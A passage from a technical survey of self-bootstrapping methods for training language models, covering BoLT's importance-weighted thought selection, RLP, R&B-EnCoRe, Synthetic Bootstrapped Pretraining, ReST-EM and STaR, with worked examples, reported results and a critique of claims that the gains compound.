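A tighter bound is a better estimate of a number, but training needs an actual thought. Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud (2017), in *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders*, supplied the connection. Sampling K thoughts and redrawing one by weight amounts to sampling once from a new distribution, which Ruan and colleagues write as q̃. The different bounds then fall in a fixed order:

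log p(X) ≥ ELBO with q̃ ≥ importance-weighted bound ≥ ELBO with q

A higher ELBO means a smaller KL divergence to the posterior, so q̃ is at least as close to the posterior as q is. Cremer and colleagues showed this effect on a model of handwritten digits trained with 50 samples per image. Reconstructions from single plain samples contained several anomalies, while those from samples redrawn by weight were much more accurate.

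In the two-route model, suppose q proposes the good route 20% of the time, as before, and the posterior probability of that route given a right answer is 43%. The weights are then 0.9 for the good route and 0.3 for the poor one. Selection yields the good route 28% of the time with two samples, 34% with four and 38.5% with eight. More samples raise this towards a limit of 43%.

If q were already the exact posterior, selection would change nothing. Every weight would be

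w = p(Z, X) / p(Z | X) = p(X)

which does not depend on the thought, so each of the K samples would have the same chance. This would be true even if all the thoughts were bad. More generally, dividing a weight by p(X) gives p(Z | X) / q(Z | X), which measures how far the model under-samples a thought compared with its own posterior. If p(X) in the example is 0.05, the less common derivation has a posterior probability of 7.2% and the model proposes it 4% of the time, or 1.8 times too rarely. The gain from selection therefore comes from a mismatch between two abilities of the same network, judging thoughts through p and writing them through q.

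### The test with one, two, four and eight samples

Ruan and colleagues tested whether more samples help in practice by varying K in the first round of their loop. They had already trained TinyLlama-1.1B on thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini. They then used this model to generate thoughts for a corpus of mathematical web pages with K set to 1, 2, 4 or 8, and trained new models on each version of the data with all other settings unchanged. Since K = 1 is plain sampling, the comparison isolates the effect of selection.

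Both the ELBO on unseen documents and accuracy on MATH rose with every increase in K. The gains also held on GSM8K and with different worked examples in the test prompts. Each result is an average over only three training runs, and Ruan and colleagues mention that scores varied a lot between runs at this scale. The consistent ordering across measures makes chance a less likely explanation, though the measures all came from the same trained models.

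The MATH result is more surprising than the ELBO result, because selection targets the ELBO directly but uses no test questions or known answers. The models all trained on the same number of thoughts, so the improvement must come from which thoughts were selected.

Still, generating eight samples takes about twice as much compute as generating four, and Ruan and colleagues settled on four as a compromise. The test also does not show whether discarding the unselected thoughts makes the best use of that compute. Kim and colleagues trained on 32 additions per document, and a useful test would compare one selected thought with several unselected ones at the same total compute.

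### How much improvement the mathematics guarantees

Ruan and colleagues call q̃ "provably better" than the current posterior sampler and describe the selection as a "policy improvement operator", a term from reinforcement learning for a step that turns one way of acting into a better one. Both descriptions are correct in the sense of the bounds above, but readers could easily take them to mean more than that.

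The proof shows that q̃ is closer to the current model's posterior, which depends on the model's own beliefs about which thoughts are plausible and what they explain. Suppose the two-route model had the success rates backwards, believing that the good route works 30% of the time and the poor one 90%. Its posterior for the good route would be 8%, and drawing more samples would move the share of good-route thoughts from 20% down towards 8%. The bound would still tighten as the theorem predicts, because drawing more samples reduces sampling error without correcting the model's beliefs.

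A small K also limits how far selection can move the distribution. A thought can be selected only if it is among the K samples, so its probability under q̃ is at most K times its probability under q. If the posterior puts 90% of its probability on a type of thought that the model writes only 1% of the time, four samples can raise that type's share to at most 4%. Reaching 90% would take at least 90 samples.

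Long thoughts cause a further problem because small per-token differences in the weights multiply. If two thoughts are each 1,000 tokens long and log(p/q) is higher for one of them by an average of 0.01 per token, the total difference is 10, which makes its weight about 22,000 times larger. The random draw then picks that thought almost every time, so a small error in the model's probabilities can determine which thought is picked. Burda and colleagues point out that the logarithm of the mean weight avoids the extreme variance that importance weighting is notorious for. This helps with estimating the bound, but not with choosing a thought, which depends on the weights themselves.

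Zhou and colleagues had this problem with reasoning that can take thousands of tokens. Their K-sample bound has the same form, with "the answer is correct" in place of the text X. To keep the weights from varying too much, they raise the ratio p(Z)/q(Z | X) to the power of one over the number of tokens, which gives the average ratio per token. In the example with 1,000 tokens, this turns a ratio of 22,000 into 1.01, and the favoured thought is selected 50.2% of the time instead of nearly always. They acknowledge that this introduces some bias, and it also means that the ratio hardly affects the selection. Their method can tolerate this because the weight has a second factor, the share of answers following the thought that are correct, which they leave unchanged.

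BoLT has no answer checker, and its algorithm uses the full, unadjusted ratio. Its thoughts are shorter because each explains only about eight sentences, but they are probably still hundreds of tokens long. In many cases, the algorithm may therefore in effect be choosing the thought with the highest weight. Ruan and colleagues mention sequential Monte Carlo, which drops or duplicates samples while they are still incomplete, as a possible improvement, but they did not try it.

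### Where BoLT departs from exact expectation-maximisation

The classical guarantee that no round lowers the likelihood needs more than a good selection step. BoLT departs from its assumptions in several places:

- The E-step uses a few samples instead of the whole posterior, so the log-likelihood can fall even when the bound rises.
- Training fits the selected thoughts only approximately. It also has two aims at once, because about half of the examples train p and the other half train q. Nothing makes the new q match the posterior of the new p, which has itself changed in the meantime.
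- In one version of the loop, every round retrains the original base model from scratch. The classical proof requires new parameters that do at least as well on the bound as the old ones, and a fresh training run might not achieve that. (The restart has a practical purpose, since it ensures that any change in the results comes from the thoughts.)
- In another version, training continues from the previous model but each round uses a new corpus. The theorem compares the likelihood of the same data before and after a round, so it has nothing to say about text that the model saw two rounds ago.
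- Likelihood stands in for ability. As the likelihood of mathematical web pages improved over the rounds, accuracy on GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt went down. A possible reason is that the models became worse at understanding ordinary language.

The loop may still work, since neural networks often train well under conditions that no theorem covers. But evidence for improvement has to come from experiments in each round, and a rising bound is weak evidence of a more capable model.

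### RLP: thoughts written before the text is visible

BoLT writes its thoughts with hindsight. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a different approach in which the model has to think first. At some point in a document, the model reads the text so far, writes a thought and then predicts the next token. The reward for the thought is its information gain:

reward = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p̄(next token | text so far)

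Here p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. If the copy gives the actual next token a probability of 10% and the model gives it 25% after the thought, the reward is log 2.5, or 0.92. The reward is negative if the model's probability is lower than the copy's. After each training step, each of the copy's parameters becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the current model's value. Hatamizadeh and colleagues want the copy to lag slightly because a frozen copy would soon be out of date, and one with no lag would leave hardly any difference to reward.

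For each chosen position, the model writes a group of thoughts, 16 in the main setting. Training then makes thoughts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. It updates the model only on the thought tokens, with no ordinary next-token training.

This connects to the weights in BoLT. Since the model writes the thought before seeing the next token, it samples from the prior p(Z), and the weight becomes

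w = p(Z) · p(X | Z) / p(Z) = p(X | Z)

The RLP reward is the logarithm of this weight minus a quantity that is the same for every thought in the group. It requires no separate q, and it avoids a ratio between the probabilities of two long passages that could become very large. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average reward never exceeds the gain in log-probability the model would get by averaging its predictions over all possible thoughts. This is the same single-sample bound, with the prior as q.

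The model can write the same kind of thought in actual use, but it has to find a helpful one without knowing what comes next, and it may write up to 2,048 tokens to predict a single token. Although the experiments used only one random position per document, processing 170 million tokens of text this way took as much computing as ordinary training on 6 billion.

RLP on 1 billion tokens raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, from 30.3% to 36.0% on a set of mathematics and science tests. Ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9%. In a separate comparison with equal computing, RLP reached 43.4% and ordinary training 38.0%, although ordinary training used 35 times as much text.

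The average score of a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model rose even more, from 42.8% to 61.3%, after RLP on only 250 million tokens. But its lead over the version without RLP shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after both received the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These averages suggest that the later training would have supplied most of the early gain anyway, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains "compound" with it. The smaller model kept more of its lead, 3.2 points out of 5.7.

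Sampling more thoughts per position made little difference in RLP. The average was 41.4% with four thoughts, 42.2% with 16 and 41.8% with 32. But RLP uses the group mainly to judge whether each thought is better than average, while BoLT draws more samples to find a better thought.

### R&B-EnCoRe: choosing what a robot should think about

*Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies almost exactly the BoLT E-step to robots. Its method, R&B-EnCoRe, is for models that receive a camera image and an instruction, write reasoning, and then choose an action. The observed data are an expert's actions, and the hidden variable is the reasoning that would lead to them.

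Such reasoning usually follows a fixed template with several kinds of notes, such as a plan, a list of visible objects, the next movement and an explanation of that movement. Ganai and colleagues suspected that some of these notes distract the model. They first created varied examples by dropping each kind of note at random, and trained a model both to write notes before an action and to write notes explaining a given action. For each expert action A, with image and instruction C, they sampled K sets of notes Z from this model, weighted each set by p(Z, A | C) / q(Z | C, A), and drew one set in proportion to the weights. They then retrained the base model on the selected notes.

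In a simulated kitchen and household benchmark, a robot arm succeeded in 79.5% of attempts with the selected notes, 78.6% with all notes and 75.9% with none. With 20 attempts at each of 90 tasks, the difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Selection more clearly shortened the notes, from 257 tokens to 129. It made more difference to success when Ganai and colleagues applied it only to the list of visible objects. The success rate was then 80.3%, compared with 76.1% for a complete list, and the share of lists that named only relevant objects rose from almost zero to 25%.

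Because the notes come in separate kinds, this experiment shows which kinds the weights remove. Ganai and colleagues prove that, with many samples, the odds that a kind of note is kept change according to how much it helps predict the expert's action. The proof assumes that the trained model includes each kind of note as often as the random dropping left it in, which they found to be roughly true.

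Useless notes should therefore keep their original share. A note that has nothing to do with the action is equally hard to predict before and after seeing the action, so its probability cancels from the numerator and denominator of the weight. Only notes that make the prediction worse should become rarer. This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's statement that selection automatically reduces uninformative notes. The same reasoning applies to BoLT, where the factor p(Z) seems to favour short and simple thoughts but cannot remove padding that is equally predictable under q.

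Ganai and colleagues tested this with weather notes for robots navigating along paths. Half of the initial examples contained such notes, as did about 37% of the selected ones. Weather became rarer than any other kind of note, so the weights shifted selection in the right direction. But selection from four samples removed only about a quarter of the weather notes, while a reader could have deleted them all at once.

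The navigation experiment is also the closest to self-improvement, because the base model wrote the initial notes itself, with the expert's path drawn on the image. Using selected notes instead of all of them raised the score from 19.6 to 39.4, on a scale where 100 means following the expert's path and 0 means going straight ahead. In a driving experiment, the collision rate was 0.30% with selected notes and 0.38% with all of them. The rate fell as K increased from 8 and levelled off at around K = 16. In each of these experiments, Ganai and colleagues did the selection and retraining only once.

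## What repeated rounds of thought bootstrapping achieved

Ruan and colleagues ran BoLT for four rounds in each of two experiments. The first used the same text in every round, so that only the thoughts could change. The second gave the model new text each round, as a developer would be more likely to do. Both started with TinyLlama-1.1B and used mathematical web pages from the FineMath collection. The paper plots the scores for each round without listing the numbers, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size.

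### Four rounds on the same text

TinyLlama cannot write latent thoughts without some training, so the experiment began with a warm start, a short stage of training on thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini. These thoughts came to about 550 million tokens for 240 million tokens of text, and TinyLlama trained once on both the text and the thoughts. The resulting model then wrote thoughts for a separate corpus of 1.92 billion tokens. It sampled four thoughts for each chunk, and the software kept one according to their weights.

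Each round started again from the original TinyLlama and trained it for two passes over the corpus and the selected thoughts. The thoughts were about 2.4 times as long as the text, so the training came to roughly 13 billion tokens. The newly trained model then wrote the thoughts for the next round. Because the text, the starting model and the amount of training stayed the same, any systematic difference between, say, the second and third models must come from the thoughts. The first round is harder to interpret because the warm-start model was trained on only an eighth as much text as the next model.

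Ruan and colleagues tested prediction on 1,000 unseen documents, measuring the importance-weighted bound with four samples per chunk and the log-probability without any thoughts. They tested problem solving on MATH and GSM8K, both few-shot, with worked examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning the model on each test's training problems. They left out the science part of MMLU because every score was below 28%, hardly better than guessing.

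| Measure | What happened over four rounds |
|---|---|
| Importance-weighted bound, unseen documents | Improved through round four |
| Log-probability of the plain text | Improved through round four |
| MATH, few-shot | Improved through round three, then levelled off |
| MATH, after fine-tuning | Improved through round four |
| GSM8K, few-shot | Fell over the rounds |
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning | Clear gain in round two, then levelled off |

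The bound could have risen just because the model's guesses moved closer to its own posterior, without any improvement in predicting the text. The plain-text measure helps check for this, and it also improved, even though plain text is an unfamiliar format for a model that has learned to expect thoughts between the chunks.

Few-shot MATH scores stopped improving while the likelihood measures and the fine-tuned MATH scores kept rising. Ruan and colleagues suspect the test is responsible. An answer is either right or wrong, so a model can get slightly better at every step of a solution without solving any more problems. The continued gain after fine-tuning supports this. But the simplest reading is that the improvements had become small by the fourth round, and a coarse test stopped detecting them before the other measures did. In smaller preliminary experiments, few-shot scores had already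 levelled off after the second round. Ruan and colleagues therefore speculate that larger models could go through more useful rounds. This is possible, but there is very little evidence for it.

They also found cases in which a thought from a later round corrected a mistake in one from an early round. They did not count how often this happened, or how often a later thought introduced a mistake that the earlier one had avoided.

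Differences this small could be due to chance. To reduce that risk, Ruan and colleagues averaged five training runs for each bootstrapped model and three for each baseline, using the best score each run reached during training. Using the best score somewhat inflates the results for all the models. The models rank in a similar order on the complete training curves, which are noisier.

### What the compute-matched baseline counts

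The bootstrapped models clearly beat two models trained on the raw corpus alone. One made two passes over the corpus, as the bootstrapped models did. The other trained on 13 billion tokens, the same total as the bootstrapped models, by making nearly seven passes. Ruan and colleagues call this second model "FLOP-matched", after floating-point operations, the usual measure of computation.

The match covers only training and leaves out the computing needed to produce the thoughts, which is large by a rough calculation. Sampling four thoughts for every chunk means generating about 18 billion tokens per round. To weight the thoughts, the model must also process each one again together with its chunk, which adds another 26 billion tokens. As a rule of thumb, processing a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so the E-step takes about as much computing as training on 15 billion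 tokens, slightly more than the whole M-step. Since a third-round model depends on thoughts from three earlier models (the warm-start model and those from the first two rounds), the whole chain takes more than six times as much computing as the baseline.

The comparison is reasonable if text is scarce and computing is plentiful, because a developer then mainly wants to know how much a model can learn from a fixed corpus. Generating thoughts is also easier to spread across machines than training. Ruan and colleagues used a mixture of data-centre and consumer graphics cards, which could work on different documents without communicating. But their result does not show that BoLT needs less compute to reach a given score. A baseline given one round's full compute would have made about 15 passes over the corpus, and there is no result for that model. It might not have gained much, because repeated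 text becomes less useful with each pass.

The comparison with raw text has another gap. Kim and colleagues point out that the BoLT study found no improvement in loss (the negative log-probability, so lower is better) from latent thoughts on mathematical web text. Models from later rounds predicted text better than those from earlier rounds, but not necessarily better than a model trained in the ordinary way. The case for BoLT over ordinary training therefore depends on the problem-solving tests. Kim and colleagues found lower loss in their own experiments with general web text, but they used thoughts from a much stronger model.

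### Why scores on school-level problems fell

Few-shot GSM8K scores fell over the rounds but stayed above those of the raw-text baselines. The arithmetic in these everyday word problems is fairly easy, and the bootstrapped models' wrong answers often seemed to come from misreading the question.

Ruan and colleagues suggest that so much mathematical text had weakened the models' understanding of ordinary language. To check, they measured how well the models predicted general web pages. The bootstrapped models did worse than the warm-start model, which had trained on far less mathematics. The raw-text baseline trained for nearly seven passes over the corpus also did worse than the one trained for two. Neither had seen self-generated thoughts, so at least some of the damage must come from the mathematical text itself.

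This explains why a bootstrapped model might be worse than the warm-start model. It explains a decline from one round to the next less well, because every round restarted from the original TinyLlama and used the same text for the same number of passes. Better thoughts would have to make the model specialise more strongly in mathematics with the same amount of training, which is possible. But the thoughts themselves might also have drifted towards a style that suits formal mathematics and neglects everyday language. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that self-generated data may amplify a model's biases, and mention the GSM8K result as a possible example. Mixing general web text into each round would help to separate the two explanations. If the GSM8K score still fell, drift in the thoughts would be the more likely cause.

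The fall disappeared after fine-tuning on GSM8K's training problems, which suggests that the models could still do the reasoning and mainly had trouble applying it to that kind of question. However, the fine-tuning taught them the kind of wording they had been misreading, and its solutions came from the same prompt that GPT-4o-mini had used for the warm start. The recovery is therefore weak evidence that the models had kept their general command of language.

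### New text in every round

Restarting from the original model each time is useful for an experiment but wasteful in practice. In the second experiment, Ruan and colleagues kept training the same model and gave it a new part of FineMath in each round. The four parts contained 960 million, 960 million, 1.92 billion and 3.84 billion tokens. The warm start was the same size as before, and the model again trained on each new corpus twice.

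Continued training can make a model forget what it learned earlier, so the researchers used a low learning rate, which limits how much each step changes the parameters. They lowered the rate further near the end of each round, since this usually produces a better model, then tested the resulting model and used it to write the next thoughts. The next round resumed training from a copy saved before this final reduction in the learning rate.

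In this set-up, a model would probably improve even if the thoughts never got any better, because it keeps training on new text. The comparison therefore needed runs that used the same text but stopped updating the model that wrote the thoughts. In one run, the warm-start model wrote the thoughts for all four rounds while a separate copy kept training on them. Other runs froze the thought-writing model after a later round.

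Updating the model that writes the thoughts gave better results than freezing it, both in likelihood and on MATH. The gap grew in the later rounds, though it was somewhat smaller in round four when the MATH prompt used an older set of worked examples. All versions had the same text, the same training schedule and three training runs each, so this is good evidence that the newer models wrote more useful thoughts. It is probably the strongest result in favour of repeating the loop, because it rules out the most obvious alternative explanation.

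### Whether the gains compound

Ruan and colleagues describe a "self-improvement loop" in which better models write better thoughts, which train better models. Both experiments support this in a modest sense, because what the model gained in one round helped in the next. For the gains to compound like interest, each improvement would also have to make the next one larger, or at least keep it from shrinking.

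The growing gap between updated and frozen writers doesn't by itself show that, because the gap would also grow if the improvements were shrinking. Suppose, on some scale of thought quality, the writer improves by 4 points in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. The frozen and updated versions are identical in round one, since the warm-start model writes the thoughts for both. In the next three rounds, the updated writer is ahead by 4, 6 and 7 points.

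The fourth corpus, which had the best thoughts, was also as large as the first three combined. A fairer test of compounding would keep the corpora the same size and compare each writer with the one from the previous round.

The likelihood graph shows a steeper trend with updated thoughts. Its horizontal axis shows the amount of text on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means that every doubling of the text brings the same gain. If that gain were 1.0 with a frozen writer and 1.3 with an updated one, the updated version's lead would grow with each doubling, but ten more doublings would still require about a thousand times as much text. Likelihood also cannot improve forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect model. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the steeper line would stay straight.

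The experiment on fixed text is a better test of whether gains can continue indefinitely, because no new text is added that could obscure a slowdown. Few-shot scores on the task that improved most consistently stopped rising after three rounds.

### How much the stronger model contributed

Neither experiment shows a model learning to write useful thoughts entirely by itself, because both used GPT-4o-mini at the start, though its contribution was fairly small. In the fixed-text experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote no thoughts for the main corpus, and the models of later rounds never trained directly on its writing. It could influence them only through the thoughts of the warm-start model.

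GPT-4o-mini therefore cannot have supplied new knowledge in rounds two and three. It could still have made those rounds possible, by setting a standard for what a thought should contain and by training TinyLlama to write derivations it would otherwise rarely produce. Selection can only choose among thoughts that the model samples, so a good starting distribution matters a great deal. Ruan and colleagues list the source of the warm start among the design choices they did not explore. A warm start written by TinyLlama, using a few examples in the prompt, would be an obvious comparison.

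Their other main reservation is the narrow scope of the experiments, which used one model with about a billion parameters, a few billion tokens and mostly mathematical text. They chose this setup partly because small models need little compute to generate thoughts and partly because differences are easy to measure in mathematics. A model can also often reconstruct with certainty the steps that mathematical text leaves out, which is not true of what a news report or a novel leaves out.

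### Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining

A larger study did without a stronger writer altogether. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, trained models with 3 and 6 billion parameters from scratch, and used only a fixed collection of web documents as the source of knowledge. Their method has the following steps:

1. Train an ordinary language model on the collection.
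2. Find pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements it.
3. Continue training the model so that it can write the second document of a pair when given the first.
4. Give it documents from the collection and let it write new, related ones.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the real and synthetic documents together.

For instance, when given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines and a promotional piece comparing the city's coffee with New York's. A small outside model, Qwen3-0.6B-Embedding, helped find the pairs but wrote none of the text.

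There is a hidden variable here too. Yang and colleagues assume that related documents d₁ and d₂ share an underlying concept c, and that the documents are independent once the concept is known. Then

p(d₂ | d₁) = Σ p(d₂ | c) · p(c | d₁)

where the sum runs over all possible concepts. To predict the second document well, the model has to infer the concept from the first, which is a kind of posterior inference. But the concept never appears as text. Nobody can read it, sample several versions or weight them, so the method has no equivalent of BoLT's selection step.

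They compared the results with two other models trained on the same number of tokens. The baseline trained on the real text about 20 times over. An "oracle" model, meant as an upper limit, had much more real text to train on. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

| Model and training tokens | Real text | Synthetic text | Baseline accuracy | Gain from synthetic text | Oracle's gain |
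|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B parameters, 200B tokens | 10B tokens | 75B tokens | 47.7% | 2.3 points | 5.5 points |
| 3B parameters, 1,000B tokens | 50B tokens | 125B tokens | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 6B parameters, 1,000B tokens | 50B tokens | 250B tokens | 58.3% | 1.3 points | 2.3 points |

Synthetic text brought between 42% and 58% of the benefit of the additional real text. Yang and colleagues see the rising share as a sign that the method works better in larger models. The trend is encouraging, but the share in the two larger runs is a ratio of two small differences. Nearly half of the 6-billion-parameter model's total gain comes from a single test, WebQS. The oracle in those runs also had only about ten times as much unique text as the baseline, not the 20 times stated in the abstract, because the collection was too small.

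The results for predicting text are weaker. On one set of unseen web pages, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell by 0.53 in the smallest run, compared with 1.02 for the oracle. With 1 trillion training tokens, perplexity fell by only 0.02 for the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.12 for the oracle. For the 6-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.06 and 0.21.

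As with BoLT, the matched budget counts only the tokens the final model trained on. It excludes the compute used to train a model to write related documents and to generate up to 250 billion tokens.

The procedure ran only once in each setting, despite the word "bootstrapped" in its name. The improved model was not used to write a better collection for its successor. One likely reason is the compute required. Ordinary pretraining of the 6-billion-parameter model alone took 265,000 hours of processor time on Google's specialised chips, and a second round would need new synthetic documents and another full training run. A smaller trial is difficult because, as Yang and colleagues explain, very small models may not write coherent text.

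The study's error counts support one premise of repeated bootstrapping, that better models write better training data. Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smallest run, 8.7% in a run with more text, and 6.5% in a run with both more text and a larger model, compared with 1.8% of real documents. A second round would therefore start with a less accurate collection than the first, and the study provides no evidence on whether the benefits of another round would outweigh this.

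*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, presents the same method as one of three steps towards the long-term aim in its title, AI systems that keep improving themselves. The chapter follows the paper's structure, with sections on the method, the matched comparison and the quality of the synthetic documents, but none on a second round.

### Weak generators and useful rephrasings

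Kim and colleagues also made only one pass in their study of long synthetic documents, or "megadocs", and used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate all the thoughts and paraphrases. They would have preferred a generator trained on the same text as the student, but a model trained on only 200 million tokens cannot follow instructions reliably.

To argue that a model could nevertheless benefit from its own writing, they reproduce an earlier experiment by Suhas Kotha, Ludwig Schmidt and Tatsunori Hashimoto, which used 1.3 million tokens of articles with comprehension questions about them. Repeated training on the articles improved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of its own paraphrases of them improved it by 16.6%. A 3-billion-parameter model also gained from training on its own paraphrases.

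Paraphrases from a 1-billion-parameter model, however, were not useful and could even do harm at larger scales. A 70-billion-parameter generator was not much better than the 8-billion one. If the same pattern holds for repeated rounds, a loop might fail to start when the model is too weak, and might gain little from a better generator once the model is good enough.

BoLT is an apparent exception because it started with a model of only 1.1 billion parameters. But its task was different, and the model, TinyLlama, had first trained on 240 million tokens of text with examples of good thoughts. This warm start may have given it abilities that a larger model already has. BoLT also kept the original text next to every thought, so a poor thought did not replace correct information. Real text also mattered in the megadocs study. When Kim and colleagues trained on joined paraphrases without a separate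 stream of real documents, about 70% of the improvement disappeared.

Kim and colleagues also found that latent thoughts and joined paraphrases let the student train for about five times as many steps before it began to overfit, that is, to memorise the training data at the expense of unseen text. When they instead used the training settings that suited separate paraphrases, the long documents still had an advantage, but it no longer grew with the number of additions. Some of the apparent benefit of more synthetic text therefore came from training longer on the same real text. This cannot explain the improvement between rounds in BoLT's fixed-text experiment, where the training length was the same in every round.

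### Later work with several rounds

Nobody appears to have published a replication of BoLT's four-round experiments, with a larger model or with general text. Independent results would be particularly useful because Hashimoto co-authored BoLT, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining and the megadocs study, and co-advised Yang's thesis.

The closest later loop is SynPro, described in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026). A generator rewrites a limited corpus, and a language model trains on the real and synthetic text until it stops improving. The developers then update the generator and add a new set of its texts to the old ones before training resumes. The update rewards the generator for writing well, staying faithful to the source document and producing text that helps the current model on a separate reference set. BoLT favours thoughts that are plausible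 and make the text easy to predict, while SynPro's reward is meant to target what the model has not yet learned. SynPro tests repeated data generation, but not whether a model's own thoughts improve over the rounds.

More rounds are easier to run in instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports nine generations of it, using new examples aimed at the model's known weaknesses. The gains diminished over the generations and then levelled off, so they did not accelerate there either, even with more than twice as many rounds as BoLT. Instruction tuning is too different from BoLT's task to show when BoLT would stop improving.

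## Expectation-maximisation with an answer checker

BoLT has to score its thoughts using the model's own probabilities. Solutions to many mathematics and programming problems can be checked more reliably, against a known answer or a set of unit tests. Singh and colleagues built their loop, ReST-EM, on such checks, treating success as the observation and the whole solution as the hidden variable. They named it after an earlier method, Reinforced Self-Training.

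### From successes to training data

Let x be a problem, y a complete solution and r(x, y) the checker's verdict, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The probability of success is the total probability of all the correct solutions:

p(success | x; θ) = Σ p(y | x; θ) · r(x, y)

The likelihood is therefore just the model's accuracy on the problem. For any distribution q(y) over solutions, the evidence lower bound is

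log p(success | x; θ) ≥ Σ q(y) · log [p(y | x; θ) · r(x, y) / q(y)]

The E-step chooses q. If q gives any probability to a wrong solution, the sum contains the logarithm of zero and the bound falls to minus infinity, so q can include only correct solutions. The best choice is the posterior:

q(y) = p(y | x; θ) · r(x, y) / p(success | x; θ)

As in the two-route model, deleting the wrong solutions from a large sample leaves the correct ones in these proportions. The derivation also covers graded rewards, where each sample is weighted in proportion to its reward.

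In the M-step, q is fixed, and the only part of the bound that depends on the new parameters is

Σ q(y) · log p(y | x; θ)

This is the usual objective of supervised fine-tuning. Sampling, filtering and fine-tuning therefore make up one round of expectation-maximisation. If the expectation and maximisation steps were both exact, no round could lower the average log-accuracy on the training problems.

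### How this differs from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with the same checker is also meant to raise accuracy, but it collects new samples more often. In ReST-EM, a fixed model generates the whole dataset, and training then takes many steps on it. In standard reinforcement learning, the model generates a small batch, is updated slightly, and then generates the next batch.

If every correct sample counts equally, expectation-maximisation and reinforcement learning take the same first training step, because the gradients of the M-step objective and the average accuracy point in the same direction at the old parameters. After that, the M-step keeps fitting the old model's correct solutions, and it would stop once it reproduced the old posterior perfectly. In the two-route model, the good route would then have a share of 43%. Reinforcement learning would continue, because its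 later samples would already contain more good-route solutions.

Singh and colleagues accepted this limitation because generating new samples throughout training takes a lot of computing for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. A large fixed dataset also lets developers generate samples and train the model separately. The filter discards wrong solutions too, whereas many reinforcement learning methods use them to make similar attempts less likely.

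### How much each problem counts

The posterior for each problem sums to 1, so in exact expectation-maximisation every problem has the same total weight. ReST-EM's pooled samples instead give more weight to problems the model already solves often.

Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions for each problem in MATH. At that rate, a problem the model solves 90% of the time would yield about 29 correct solutions, and one it solves 10% of the time would yield about three. To limit this imbalance, they kept at most 10 solutions per problem.

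| Weighting | Problem solved 90% of the time | Problem solved 10% of the time | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct sample counts once | 29 | 3 | 9 to 1 |
| At most 10 samples per problem | 10 | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| Exact expectation-maximisation | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Exact weights would count each of the 29 solutions as 1/29 and each of the three as 1/3. The cap only partly achieves this, because all problems that the model solves more than about 31% of the time (10 out of 32) count equally, but harder ones still count for less.

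Pooling without a cap in effect changes the goal from average log-accuracy to average accuracy. For average accuracy, raising a problem's success rate from 10% to 20% counts as much as raising it from 80% to 90%. For average log-accuracy, the first improvement counts for 0.69 and the second for only 0.12. Zhou and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards also weights each problem by its success rate p. In GRPO, a widely used variant, the weight is √(p / (1 − p)). Both weightings give a problem with a 90% success rate nine times the weight of one with a 10% success rate.

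A model that could fit each problem separately would learn both, whatever their weights. The weights matter because all the problems share the same parameters and training stops after a limited number of steps. The 9 to 1 ratio still overstates the bias somewhat. The model already assigns high probability to the easy problem's solutions, so each one changes the parameters less.

Hard problems can also drop out altogether, which is a more serious departure from exact expectation-maximisation. An exact E-step would give full weight both to a problem with a 10% success rate and to one with a 1% success rate, but the chance that 32 samples contain no correct solution is about 3% for the first and 72% for the second.

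### STaR and solutions written with the answer in view

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had already met a severe form of this difficulty in *STaR*. Their model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, wrote one solution per problem using greedy sampling, which always chooses the most probable next token. Problems it failed contributed nothing to training, so progress ended when the model stopped solving new training problems.

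The remedy was to show the model the answer. For a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model explains that the answer should be a place for groceries on the way to the till. If the explanation ends in the right answer, it is added to the training data with the hint removed, as if the model had found it unaided. Each round fine-tunes the original GPT-J on the correct greedy solutions and these hinted ones.

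With the hint, the model can write solutions that it would rarely find from the question alone, much as BoLT writes its thoughts with hindsight. BoLT gives less weight to thoughts that would be implausible without hindsight. STaR has no such correction, so it may train the model on reasoning that makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer.

The benefit of hints depended on the task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J reached 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly, 68.8% with STaR but no hints, and 72.5% with hints. On an addition task, the model without hints had to become good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next. With hints it learned several lengths at once, and accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. On GSM8K, hints added solutions for only another 0.5% of the training problems, and accuracy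 was 10.7% with hints and 10.1% without.

Singh and colleagues left out hints because, in early tests, hints led to many more solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. They instead sampled at a temperature of 0.7 so that the model could try several approaches. Zelikman and colleagues had rejected higher temperatures because these gave them the same kind of faulty solution and worse models. The strength of the starting model may explain the disagreement, because a stronger model is more likely to reason soundly even when its samples vary. The starting model does need some ability, and the older GPT-2 was too weak to start the loop even on arithmetic.

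### TRICE and a stored solution for every problem

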